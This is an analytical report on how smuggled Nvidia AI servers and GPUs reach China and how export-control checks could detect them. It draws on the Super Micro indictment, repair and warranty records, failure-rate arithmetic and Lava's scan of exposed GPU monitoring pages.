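The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the prosecutors' account. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a South-East Asian company, identified in the indictment only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repackaged them and shipped them to China. To get Super Micro to approve the orders, the defendants and Company-1's executives produced false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

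Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department. People often misquote this as the amount smuggled. The department gives a value for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went to China. Megaspeed was rushing to buy in the same weeks, ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule.

At roughly $34,000 per GPU, the price in Megaspeed's customs records, $510 million would buy about 15,000 GPUs and $2.5 billion about 74,000. Servers of this kind usually hold eight GPUs, so the smaller sum would buy nearly 1,900 servers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement issued by its Washington office, an FBI official refers to only "hundreds of servers". That looks too low, and the Manhattan prosecutors' version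 uses "significant quantities" instead.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denied diversion in 2025 partly by pointing to the weight of the hardware. He told reporters that the company's Grace Blackwell system is nearly two tons and that nobody would be putting it in a pocket or a backpack, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). That weight rules out smuggling in a suitcase, but a front company could still hire a freight firm to move the system.

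According to a summary of the charges, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators showed inspectors replicas in place of the real machines, at Super Micro's own audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department check that December.

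Because a customer can supply false leases, comparing deliveries with a site's power and floor space, the method that raised doubts about Megaspeed, works only if the site figures come from someone else, such as the landlord or the electricity company. Company-1's size should also have drawn attention, since it accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China (2026).

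Unlike the Megaspeed case, this one allegedly involved insiders at the seller. Know-your-customer checks are designed for a seller that wants the truth from a buyer who may lie. If the indictment is right, a director of the company was helping the buyer answer the company's questions, so a more detailed questionnaire would not have helped much.

### Pleas and open inquiries

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro cofounder, consultant plead not guilty in US AI chip diversion case*). On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty to the three original conspiracy counts and a fourth count of conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He did so under an agreement with prosecutors, and the court is to sentence him on 8 September 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads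 guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Nobody has disclosed whether he will testify. Liaw still denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang is a fugitive.

The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' claim that a conspiracy existed, but the allegations against Liaw remain unproven.

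It is also unclear who bought the servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 is a Thai firm and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese group whose contract started Megaspeed's growth. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware.

Super Micro presents itself as a victim. In a March letter to stakeholders, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) wrote that the scheme had deceived both the federal authorities and the company's compliance team. The Justice Department is more cautious about whether the authorities were deceived, and describes the December display only as an "attempt" to pass the inspection. An inquiry led by the company's independent directors ended in August and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The company gave few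 details of the findings but dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development. Investigators in Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July.

### Ratings for the physical checks

Avellar and Grunewald cite the indictment as a warning to inspectors. They describe six ways to check where exported chips are, and rate the effectiveness of each as low, medium or high. One method is the ping-based check, which times a chip's replies. The other five depend on someone examining papers, machines or pictures of machines.

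| Check | What a clean result shows | What it leaves open | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | The papers agree with each other up to the last recorded delivery | Where the chips went next; whether the papers are genuine | Low |
| On-site inspection | Equipment with the right serial numbers was there that day | Whether it is the real equipment, if nobody runs it | High |
| Fixed-camera video inspection | Equipment of the right appearance stayed in view | Whether the pictures and the equipment are genuine | Medium |
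| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Equipment of the right appearance was there during the call | The same, and what happens after the call | Medium |
| Random return request | A named chip could reach a US office within a day or two | All the chips that nobody asked for | High |

These ratings are the judgements of two well-informed people, not results from trials in which one team hid chips and another looked for them. The "high" for on-site inspection assumes a thorough inspector. If the inspector only reads labels, the inspection is a kind of document check and should be rated closer to the "low" in the first row.

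### Following the papers

To trace chips through export documents, a reviewer picks some at random and follows their paperwork from the factory to the final building. The reviewer first checks that the export was allowed by comparing the licence with the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's statement of end use. The reviewer then checks that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. American exporters must also file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can read those filings. The exporter's own staff, BIS or an outside auditor can do the review. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

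Checking shipping records would probably have found nothing wrong with the shipments to Company-1. Super Micro sent servers to Taiwan and Company-1 received them, so every waybill up to that point could be genuine. The illegal leg of the journey began after the last document in Super Micro's files, and a logistics company abroad had the records of it. The false statement was about who would use the servers, which a waybill does not show.

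Cruder schemes are easier to catch, and one led to the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area man, pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. His company had been inactive for the previous ten years. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, then sent them abroad through Singapore and Malaysia. The shipping papers described them as "Computer Servers" or, according to prosecutors quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), "adapter modules". Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

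Comparing Hsu's purchase orders with his export filings would have revealed the mismatch, but different people held them. The supplier had made a domestic sale and had no reason to see the export filing. BIS could read the filing but did not automatically see a sale between two American companies. Tracing documents is most useful when one reviewer can see both ends of a transaction, and a vendor rarely can after its chips are sold.

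Avellar and Grunewald would use the method mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They expect it to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication.

### Matching serial numbers on site

Before an on-site inspection, the company hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of arriving shipments. On site, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare the total number of chips with the records.

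Records are a weak point of inspections. BIS has the quantities and end users that exporters have reported, but the quantities are totals of everything ever shipped to a customer, not its current stock. BIS requires inventory logs only from Data Center Validated End Users, operators it has approved in advance, which must also report twice a year. An inspection can still be useful without a proper list, since an inspector who expects thousands of GPUs and finds a small office can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

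Sampling makes the work manageable. If a fraction *f* of the machines has gone, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one missing machine is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the machines are missing, 22 checks give a 90% chance of finding a missing machine. If one in a hundred is missing, the same chance requires 230 checks. If the buyer has shipped every machine to China, one check is enough.

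The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a missing machine whenever they pick one. If a convincing substitute stands in its place and they recognise it only with probability *q*, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ. If substitutes always pass, *q* is zero and so is the chance of detection, whether inspectors check 22 labels or thousands. In that case, only a better test of each machine would improve detection.

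A label or document identifies an object only if nobody can move it to another object. A serial number on a sticker can be moved, and so can an inventory entry, which is only someone's claim that a certain machine bears a certain number. Checking them can catch honest mistakes and lazy fraud. Against a deliberate effort, a match shows only that someone has the right numbers, which any company that received the goods has.

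Inspectors who count chips therefore also need to check them while they are powered on. Avellar and Grunewald recommend in a footnote that inspectors screen chips by serial number and then confirm them with attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity cryptographically using a built-in secret key that a replica lacks. They also advise inspectors to test whether equipment works, look for signs of tampering on labels, and check the identity of the company's representatives against names submitted beforehand. Switching a server on would expose a non-working copy, but it would not distinguish the chip on the list from another of the same model.

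Nvidia can help an inspector check chips in a way that it can't with documents. It put the keys in its chips, so it can help establish that a reply comes from one of them, even if a server builder, a distributor and a reseller have each owned the chip since. But the reply doesn't show where the chip is, so someone still has to stand next to the machine or have another way of knowing its location.

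Running the servers takes time. A stored server has to be unpacked and connected to a suitable power supply, which an ordinary warehouse may lack. If unpacking, connecting and testing took half an hour per server, a sample of 22 would take eleven hours. An inspector could reasonably start with one or two, because if all the real servers were gone, testing the first would show it. A buyer that could not get even two servers running would also have to explain why it had left hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware idle.

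The Justice Department alleges that Sun and another broker used advance knowledge of the Commerce Department's check to prepare the warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced inspections, but these are harder to arrange abroad, where BIS depends on the buyer's consent or the local government's help, as it did at Megaspeed.

### Inspecting by video

Inspectors can check a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. The data centre can install fixed cameras, and staff can show the inspectors server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers over a secure link. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an inspector says where to go and which racks to open. These walkthroughs suit sites where fixed cameras can't be installed, and inspectors can also use them to follow up a red flag.

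Avellar and Grunewald worry most about fake video. Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so a company could replace the feed from an empty room with a synthetic one of a full room. Their safeguards include cameras with built-in identity certificates, each placed in another's field of view, and unpredictable requests, such as holding up a code the auditor has just supplied. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to fool several independent systems at once.

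These safeguards establish that the images are authentic, but the Super Micro allegations concern whether the equipment shown is real. An authentic video of a replica would pass all of them. Staff can also supply screen captures from the data centre's own monitoring system, but those come from the party under inspection. A video inspector would do better to name a server and ask for a fresh attestation from its chips during the call.

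Fixed cameras keep recording between inspections. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras at Company-1's warehouse captured the preparations for the December check. The footage gave investigators better evidence than a scheduled tour was likely to provide. A vendor or auditor with continuous access to such footage might have seen the preparations before the inspection, but someone would have to watch the footage, and few customers would welcome an outsider's cameras.

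Inspectors who visit only the addresses on an export file will miss diverted chips, because those chips will be at an address that nobody has declared. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early system concentrated on the facilities that governments declared, and this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency later began to assess everything it knew about a country as a whole.

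### Asking for a chip back

Under a random return request, BIS would pick a chip by serial number and tell its owner to send it to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check it against export records and send it back. An owner that could not deliver the chip in time would face an investigation or an inspection.

The burden on honest owners should be small, because data centres already remove and replace failed GPUs, and BIS could lend a substitute while it has the original. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, though no export authority uses it yet.

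The advantage of an embassy inspection is that the owner has to hand over the hardware itself, which staff can take their time to examine and run. Company-1 could have passed one with a replica only if staff did nothing more than read the label. Avellar and Grunewald say that staff would need training to recognise swapped serial numbers and copies.

The 48-hour deadline is less convincing. A passed test shows that the chip was close enough to arrive in time, and a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes only about four hours, so an owner would have time to fetch a chip back from China. The proposed requirement to use a large courier company creates an independent record of where the parcel began its journey, but not of where the chip was the day before. A 24-hour limit would be much better, and several simultaneous requests better still, since it is harder to retrieve twenty chips from twenty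 racks than one. The sampling formula applies here as well, so occasional requests would be unlikely to catch an owner that diverted 1% of its GPUs.

The larger obstacle is administrative. BIS would need a central register of who owns each chip, and foreign resellers and governments would have to cooperate to keep it current as chips are resold. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Nvidia or a server builder could write a similar duty into its sales contracts without waiting for BIS, at least for customers that buy from it directly.

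### Who would do the inspecting

BIS cannot inspect on the scale of the trade. Avellar and Grunewald blame its small budget and outdated technology, and recommend saving site visits for high-risk exports. The $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would also have to cover the bureau's other work. The two known cases suggest that inspections can come late. BIS agents visited Megaspeed about a year after the Commerce Department began looking into it. Commerce checked Company-1 about seven months after the alleged rush of spring 2025, and prosecutors say the servers the check was meant to find were in China by then.

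Avellar and Grunewald would therefore let private auditors do much of the checking. BIS would accredit firms to review documents, count chips on site and direct video walkthroughs, and would give them secure access to the export filings it holds. The auditors would report to BIS, which would decide whether to investigate further. The number of inspectors could then grow with the trade, and exporters would pay for the audits.

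That last feature is also the main objection, as it is for audits of customer checks, because a company with something to hide will look for the firm least likely to ask questions. The "friendly" auditor in the indictment is an extreme example. In a separate case, according to Covering Katy News, prosecutors have charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Beijing-owned company in Virginia, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

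Super Micro's history also counts against reviews that a company commissions itself. In 2024 a board member examined 11 of its export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut points out that, by the prosecutors' dates, the smuggling was under way at the time. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, draws the same lesson. However, the accounting firm EY abruptly resigned in the middle of its audit of Super Micro in 2024. Outside auditors sometimes give up a fee to protect their reputation, and regulators can act on a public resignation.

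The conflict of interest comes mostly from letting the company choose its auditor. BIS could instead assign auditors at random from the accredited list and pay them from a fee it collects on each controlled export. It could also re-inspect a small share of the sites that auditors had passed, and withdraw accreditation from firms that missed what its own officers found. Re-inspections would be a better use of a few BIS inspectors than sending them to warehouses one at a time, because each repeat visit would put pressure on every auditor on the list. The whole arrangement would cost exporters more than picking the cheapest firm themselves, and they would probably resist it.

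## Nvidia's refusal to service smuggled chips: repair and software records

A vendor could learn from repair requests where some of its GPUs ended up, because an owner who wants a free replacement must give a serial number and an address, and usually has to send in the faulty part. Nvidia talks about repair mainly as a way to deter smuggling. On 24 June 2026, after the company's annual stockholder meeting, Jensen Huang said smugglers would have trouble getting its hardware to work because Nvidia would not support or repair it. He called building data centres from smuggled products a dead end, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

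If he were right, vendors would have much less need to track their chips, because smuggled ones would soon stop being useful.

### Repairing Nvidia chips without Nvidia

About a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia's AI chips by July 2025, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg. One Shenzhen firm said it had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. It then set up a separate company that repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test room for 256 servers, where staff simulate a customer's data centre. Another Shenzhen firm said it had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them and could handle up to 200 a month. The services include software tests, fan replacement, and repairs to circuit boards and memory.

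Both firms said they mostly fix H100s. The United States banned sales of the H100 to China before the chip launched, so an H100 under repair in Shenzhen in 2025 had very probably arrived in breach of the controls. The A100 had been on the market for over two years before its ban, so a broken one may be there legally.

A spokesperson for Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The economic claim is hard to believe. The second firm charges about 10% of a GPU's original price per repair. Industry sources say an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so an owner would have to repair 20% to 50% of a fleet each year, at a cost of about 2% to 5% of the fleet's original price. Smuggling adds far more, since The Next Web puts the price of a server with Nvidia's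 B300 chips in China at about $1 million, nearly double the US list price. The repair estimate leaves out lost computing time and chips that nobody can repair, but those would have to be very expensive to change this conclusion.

Industry sources told Reuters that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* says the news site The Information reported in 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed a model using thousands of chips that were dismantled abroad and brought into China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached the country. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million GPUs, using only the chips' power rating. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest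 of the servers, the number would be nearer one million. Both counts estimate how many GPUs arrived, and some may be idle.

Lenders also seem to expect the hardware to keep its value. Shanghai Innovation Bank lent the company Shanghai Shuoyao 96 million yuan against collateral that included a GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's most powerful systems, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

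Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the published models of DeepSeek and three other Chinese AI companies contain traces of the chips that trained them. He says that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values whose pattern depends on the exact GPU, and that these traces point to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) treats this as support for smuggling estimates. Even if the method works, it identifies the type of chip and not its location, and Chinese companies also rent Blackwell GPUs abroad.

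Huang's argument is stronger for the newest systems than for the H100 and older chips, where the evidence is against it. A GB300 NVL72 has 72 GPUs in one cabinet, and far more can go wrong in it than in an eight-GPU server. Independent firms may struggle to maintain such systems for some time.

### What the records contain

Vendors and server builders hold several kinds of records that could help them trace a chip. The table shows what each typically contains, though this varies by company and contract.

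| Record | Identity, place and date | Who holds it | Does the chip run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty registration | Serial number, model, start of cover, sometimes the buyer | Server builder, or Nvidia for its own systems | Yes |
| Return request | Serial number of the failed part, claimant, return address, date | Whoever gave the warranty | Yes, until something breaks |
| Support contract | Named customer, covered systems, often a site, start and end dates | Nvidia, server builder or reseller | Yes |
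| Licence check for paid software | Licence holder, number of GPUs covered, date of the check | Nvidia, or the customer if it runs its own licence server | Yes, though the paid program may not |
| Download account | Name, employer and email as the user typed them, file and date | Nvidia or the server builder | Yes |

The return request is the most useful of these records because it ties a serial number to a person who has the part. The address on it is where the owner wants the replacement sent, which may be an office far from the data centre. A support contract describes the site in more detail, but the customer supplies that information.

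Software records are even weaker evidence than repair records. Nvidia offers its standard drivers, the programs that let a computer use a GPU, on a public website, along with CUDA, the free programming software that much AI work depends on. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can pass it on. A customer with a paid licence can run the licence server in its own building, so Nvidia may never see the individual licence checks. Some firmware, the low-level software stored on the hardware, does require an account, but one account holder can supply many machines. Programs that contact Nvidia directly also reveal an internet address, which is a separate kind of evidence.

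Updates matter to a chip's owner. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,857 errors on A100s in an on-board processor that takes over work from the driver. More than 99% of them left the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The newer H100s had only three such errors, over a much shorter period, and the researchers credit the improvement partly to better drivers. Losing access to updates would therefore hurt a smuggler, but anyone can download them from a public page.

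The Shanghai rack shows what an outsider can learn from a serial number. Shuoyao had to identify its collateral, so the number appeared in documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026. Bloomberg's reporters entered it in a public warranty database, which returned the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, and a model name matching a GB300 NVL72. They asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack and when. The Straits Times reports that Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy.

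The borrower had little reason to invent the serial number, since a lender wants to be able to find equipment it may have to seize. That makes the number better evidence than a label in a warehouse prepared for inspectors. Gigabyte's sales records could identify the first buyer, and investigators could then ask that buyer about the next one. The rack is at the Shanghai project linked to Alice Huang, so its sales history could also help show whether Megaspeed supplied it. Another company at the site disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes them much harder to trace.

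### How many failures a fleet should produce

A lack of repair requests can also suggest to a vendor that a customer's GPUs are somewhere else. GPUs fail at a fairly predictable rate, so a customer with thousands of them should be sending some back.

Cui and colleagues studied 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, observing 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. That is six replacements in roughly 1,340 GPU-years, or 0.45% a year. At that rate, which Avellar and Grunewald also give, a fleet of 2,000 would need about nine replacements a year.

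A vendor can use this rate to judge silence. If each GPU has a yearly chance *r* of needing replacement, and the owner claims a share *c* of replacements from the vendor, the chance that a fleet of *N* makes no claim in a year is

(1 − *rc*)ᴺ

The results below are the author's own arithmetic, with *r* at 0.45%.

| Fleet | Expected replacements in a year | Chance of no claim if the owner claims them all | Chance of no claim if the owner claims one in ten |
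|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GPUs | 0.3 | 75% | 97% |
| 500 GPUs | 2.3 | 10% | 80% |
| 2,000 GPUs | 9 | about 0.01% | 41% |

An honest owner of 2,000 GPUs who claimed every replacement would therefore go a full year without a claim only about once in 8,000 years. A lack of claims on 64 GPUs, or eight ordinary servers, is almost no evidence of smuggling, because an honest owner would have a 42% chance of making none even over a full three-year warranty.

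The last column of the table matters more than the exact failure rate. Suppose a smuggler never makes a claim. A year without claims from 2,000 GPUs would then multiply the odds of diversion by about 8,000 if honest owners claim every replacement, but only by about 2.5 if they claim one in ten. Many honest owners would claim far fewer than all of them, because large data centres keep spare parts and some claims go to the server builder. Nvidia would need to combine its records with those of server builders such as Dell or Super Micro before drawing any conclusion.

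The formula also assumes that GPUs fail independently, but a faulty batch or a broken cooling system can disable many at once. For the same average failure rate, this clustering makes a year without failures more likely, so the probability for 2,000 GPUs is higher than the very small figure the formula gives.

The rate is uncertain because it rests on only six replacements, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 1% a year. Even at the low end, a fleet of 2,000 would have only a 4% chance of going a year without a replacement. The rate may also differ in other fleets, because the Illinois GPUs were liquid-cooled and averaged about 50% utilization, and the H100s were built into a module with an Nvidia processor. The six exclude parts that staff replaced during testing, before the machines entered service, so a newly installed fleet should produce more claims than the formula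 predicts.

Published failure rates for busier machines are far higher. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, GPU and memory failures interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, which extrapolates to about 9% a year, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) describe failures as a daily event in fleets above 10,000 GPUs. But an interruption often ends with a restart rather than a replacement. The H100s in Illinois logged 1,821 serious errors and needed two replacements. A vendor that used the 9% figure to predict warranty claims would expect too many, and would accuse many honest customers whose claims fell short.

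Nvidia doesn't need these numbers because it can see how often comparable customers return the same model. Megaspeed would have suited this comparison, since Nvidia supplied it with parts under warranty. At a replacement rate of 0.45%, its 136,000 imported GPUs should have produced about 600 replacements a year if they were all running, and about 200 if only a third were. A vendor with a good count of returns could tell those two cases apart, but it could not tell diverted GPUs from GPUs still in their boxes, because neither would produce claims.

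Working backwards from repairs gives a rough size for the GPU fleet that the Chinese repair trade serves. The two Shenzhen firms can together repair up to 8,400 chips a year. That would correspond to nearly 1.9 million GPUs at the 0.45% rate, but only about 17,000 to 42,000 if each GPU needs repair every two to five years. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled GPUs up to the end of 2025, which Blaze Media gives as 290,000 to 1.6 million, falls between these figures, but the range is so wide that almost any estimate would. The calculation is also uncertain because the firms gave their capacity, not their output, some of the chips may be legal A100s, and GPUs that have run constantly for years fail more often than new ones.

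### What the vendor loses by refusing

If a customer with a large fleet still under warranty files no claims, that can justify asking it to show its GPUs. The lack of claims doesn't establish where the GPUs are, and on its own it falls far short of the evidence needed for a prosecution. A normal number of claims doesn't establish their location either. A front company in Singapore that bought 2,000 GPUs and sent them to China could ship the broken ones back to its registered address and claim replacements in its own name, and its warranty record would look normal to Nvidia.

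A service request from someone who shouldn't have the chip is the record most likely to expose a diversion. If Nvidia sold a GPU through a Malaysian reseller and a laboratory in Shenzhen asks for it to be repaired, the serial number connects the two. Nvidia's refusal to service smuggled chips discourages these requests. Owners in China know they will be turned away, so they pay a local workshop, and the serial numbers end up with firms that would talk to Reuters only anonymously.

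Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, but before refusing a request, its staff could ask for the chip's serial number, look up the original sale and send the result to BIS. Some owners would probably supply the number, because owning and repairing these chips is legal in China and a university technician has less to hide than a smuggler. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that public records show research institutes and universities there buying restricted chips as recently as November 2026.

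Each of those requests would also raise suspicion about the reseller that first bought the chip, so the information could cost Nvidia some sales. Refusing service costs Nvidia very little by comparison. At Shenzhen's repair prices, the refusal costs owners of smuggled H100s perhaps 2% to 5% of the chips' original price a year.

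## Restricted GPUs on Chinese internet addresses: what a connection reveals

Connecting a smuggled GPU carelessly to the internet can reveal it, even if the owner never sends it to Nvidia for repair. On 22 October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported that it had found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs on internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Of these, 374 were from the recent Blackwell generation, including 32 B300s, which need a US licence for export to China. Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, linked the B300s to the state-owned carrier China Telecom, but Lava's own post does not name the carrier, according to The Vanguard USA.

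### What Lava found

The data came from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators install to monitor their own GPUs. It reads each chip's temperature, load, memory use, power draw and errors, and puts the readings on a web page for the operator's other software to collect. Nvidia does not receive this data. Operators are supposed to keep the page on an internal network, but some had left it open to anyone.

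Lava scanned for such pages four times between March and May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Lava found more than 2,000 servers with over 12,000 GPUs, worth about $100 million and belonging to nearly 300 organisations. None of the pages asked for a password. Lava inferred each server's country from its internet address.

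Each page gave the exact model of every GPU and its UUID, a unique identifier similar to a serial number. Some servers also ran a second monitoring program that disclosed the machine's name, operating system and network hardware, which in one case was enough to identify the server as a particular Dell model. Where both programs were accessible, Lava could match a GPU to the server that housed it.

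Not every GPU in the Chinese total is suspicious. It includes 160 RTX 4090Ds, a gaming card that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It also includes 1,156 RTX 4090s, which the United States has restricted only since 2023, so some could have arrived legally before then. The 374 Blackwell GPUs are of four models, and Nvidia also sells gaming cards of that generation, but about 86% were in groups of eight, which is typical of servers for AI work. The 32 B300s are the clearest grounds for suspicion. Nvidia announced the chip in March 2025, after the controls began, so no B300 can have reached China before the rules applied to it.

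Lava's first post, on 8 October, counted only 1,967 GPUs in China, fewer than in the United States (5,274) or Romania (2,054). The later total of 4,724 can't come from the same sample, because the three countries would then account for practically all 12,000 GPUs, leaving none for the rest of the world. Lava may have scanned again or counted differently, but press accounts of the second post don't explain the difference. The rise from 1,967 to 4,724 is therefore not good evidence that smuggling grew.

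Lava cautioned that the location of an internet address "is not definitive", because a machine in another country could send its traffic through a relay in China, such as a proxy or VPN. It also said that its finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred". Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* goes further and states that the chips are in a Chinese data centre.

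### How an internet address becomes a place

An IP address is a number used to deliver data to a particular internet connection. It contains no coordinates. IP geolocation means estimating a place from that number, using records mostly created for other purposes.

The oldest of these are registry records. Five regional registries assign blocks of addresses to carriers and large companies, and publish each holder's name and country. The country is normally where the holder is registered, but the holder may use the block elsewhere or lease it to another company. Routing data is more current. Networks constantly announce to one another which blocks they can reach, so an outsider can see which carrier now delivers traffic to an address. That is one way to link an address to China Telecom, but the carrier also operates network equipment outside China, so its name alone doesn't show which country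 the address is in.

Commercial databases combine both sources with other clues, such as city codes in router names, measured delays, and the locations that phones report when they use a connection. A customer looks up an address and gets a country, usually a city, and sometimes a radius of uncertainty.

Companies that sell databases of internet address locations generally claim to get the country right for well over 95% of addresses, but their results for cities are much worse and vary by country. Data centres are harder to locate than homes because they lack phones that report their position, and because hosting companies often lease addresses from abroad. When a database has only the country, it may still return a precise-looking point. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that the database company MaxMind had assigned more than 600 million American addresses to a default point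 on a Kansas farm, where police and angry strangers kept turning up. So an address might support the claim that a GPU is in China, but not that it is at the Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang.

Even a perfect database would locate only the point where a machine's traffic enters the public internet. A company can put that point in another country by sending the traffic through a VPN or a rented gateway. A smuggler in China worried about discovery would choose a gateway in, say, Singapore to make the GPUs look legal.

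GPUs outside China can also appear to be in China for innocent reasons. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia may connect them to its offices by a private line, and some of their traffic could then appear to come from China. This could explain Lava's B300s only if someone had also set up the Chinese gateway to let strangers reach a monitoring page in Malaysia, which is possible but odd. On balance, misleading addresses are more likely to hide restricted GPUs in China than to make GPUs elsewhere appear to be there.

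Mistakes in the database are a separate risk. Suppose it wrongly places 1% of foreign addresses in China, which is pessimistic because a wrong entry could name any country. About 20 of Lava's roughly 2,000 addresses would then be false sightings. The Blackwell GPUs in groups of eight make up about 40 servers, so if each server had its own address, errors at that rate could not account for them all. But the 32 B300s may have been in only four servers, and if those shared a block of addresses, a single wrong entry could misplace them all.

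### What Nvidia could look up

Lava could see the UUIDs but had no list of who bought the GPUs. Nvidia makes the chips, so it should be able to match each UUID to a serial number and then to a sale. The sales record would show the first buyer, the date and the terms, including any export licence. For a B300, the first buyer would often be a server builder, which would have to check its own records to find the next buyer.

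Bloomberg's reporters tried to trace the GB300 rack in Shanghai by its serial number, but Gigabyte would not tell them who had bought it. Nvidia is in a stronger position to find out because Gigabyte depends on it for chips, so Nvidia could make further supply conditional on an answer.

Matching would also help show whether the data was genuine. The monitoring page is unsigned plain text, so anyone could set up a server that falsely reports having B300s. But UUIDs are so long that an invented one would not match a real GPU by chance. If all 32 identifiers belonged to B300s that Nvidia had sold, the page would almost certainly be showing real chips or a copy of another machine's readings. It would also be significant if all 32 had gone to one buyer.

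The first buyer may have done nothing wrong. The Straits Times reports that this equipment often passes through several hands, and that smuggled hardware was in many cases first sold to a buyer in an unrestricted place. A match would give investigators a starting point and could show whether the chips came through a known smuggling route. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of B300s to China. If Lava's chips trace back to the same sellers, prosecutors may already have the explanation; otherwise, the chips came through another route that nobody has found.

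An outsider without sales records can still track a GPU over time by its UUID. If the same UUID appears at a Malaysian address in March and a Chinese one in May, either the chip or its network connection has moved. Repeated scans could catch some diversions in progress, as long as the owner keeps leaving the UUID exposed.

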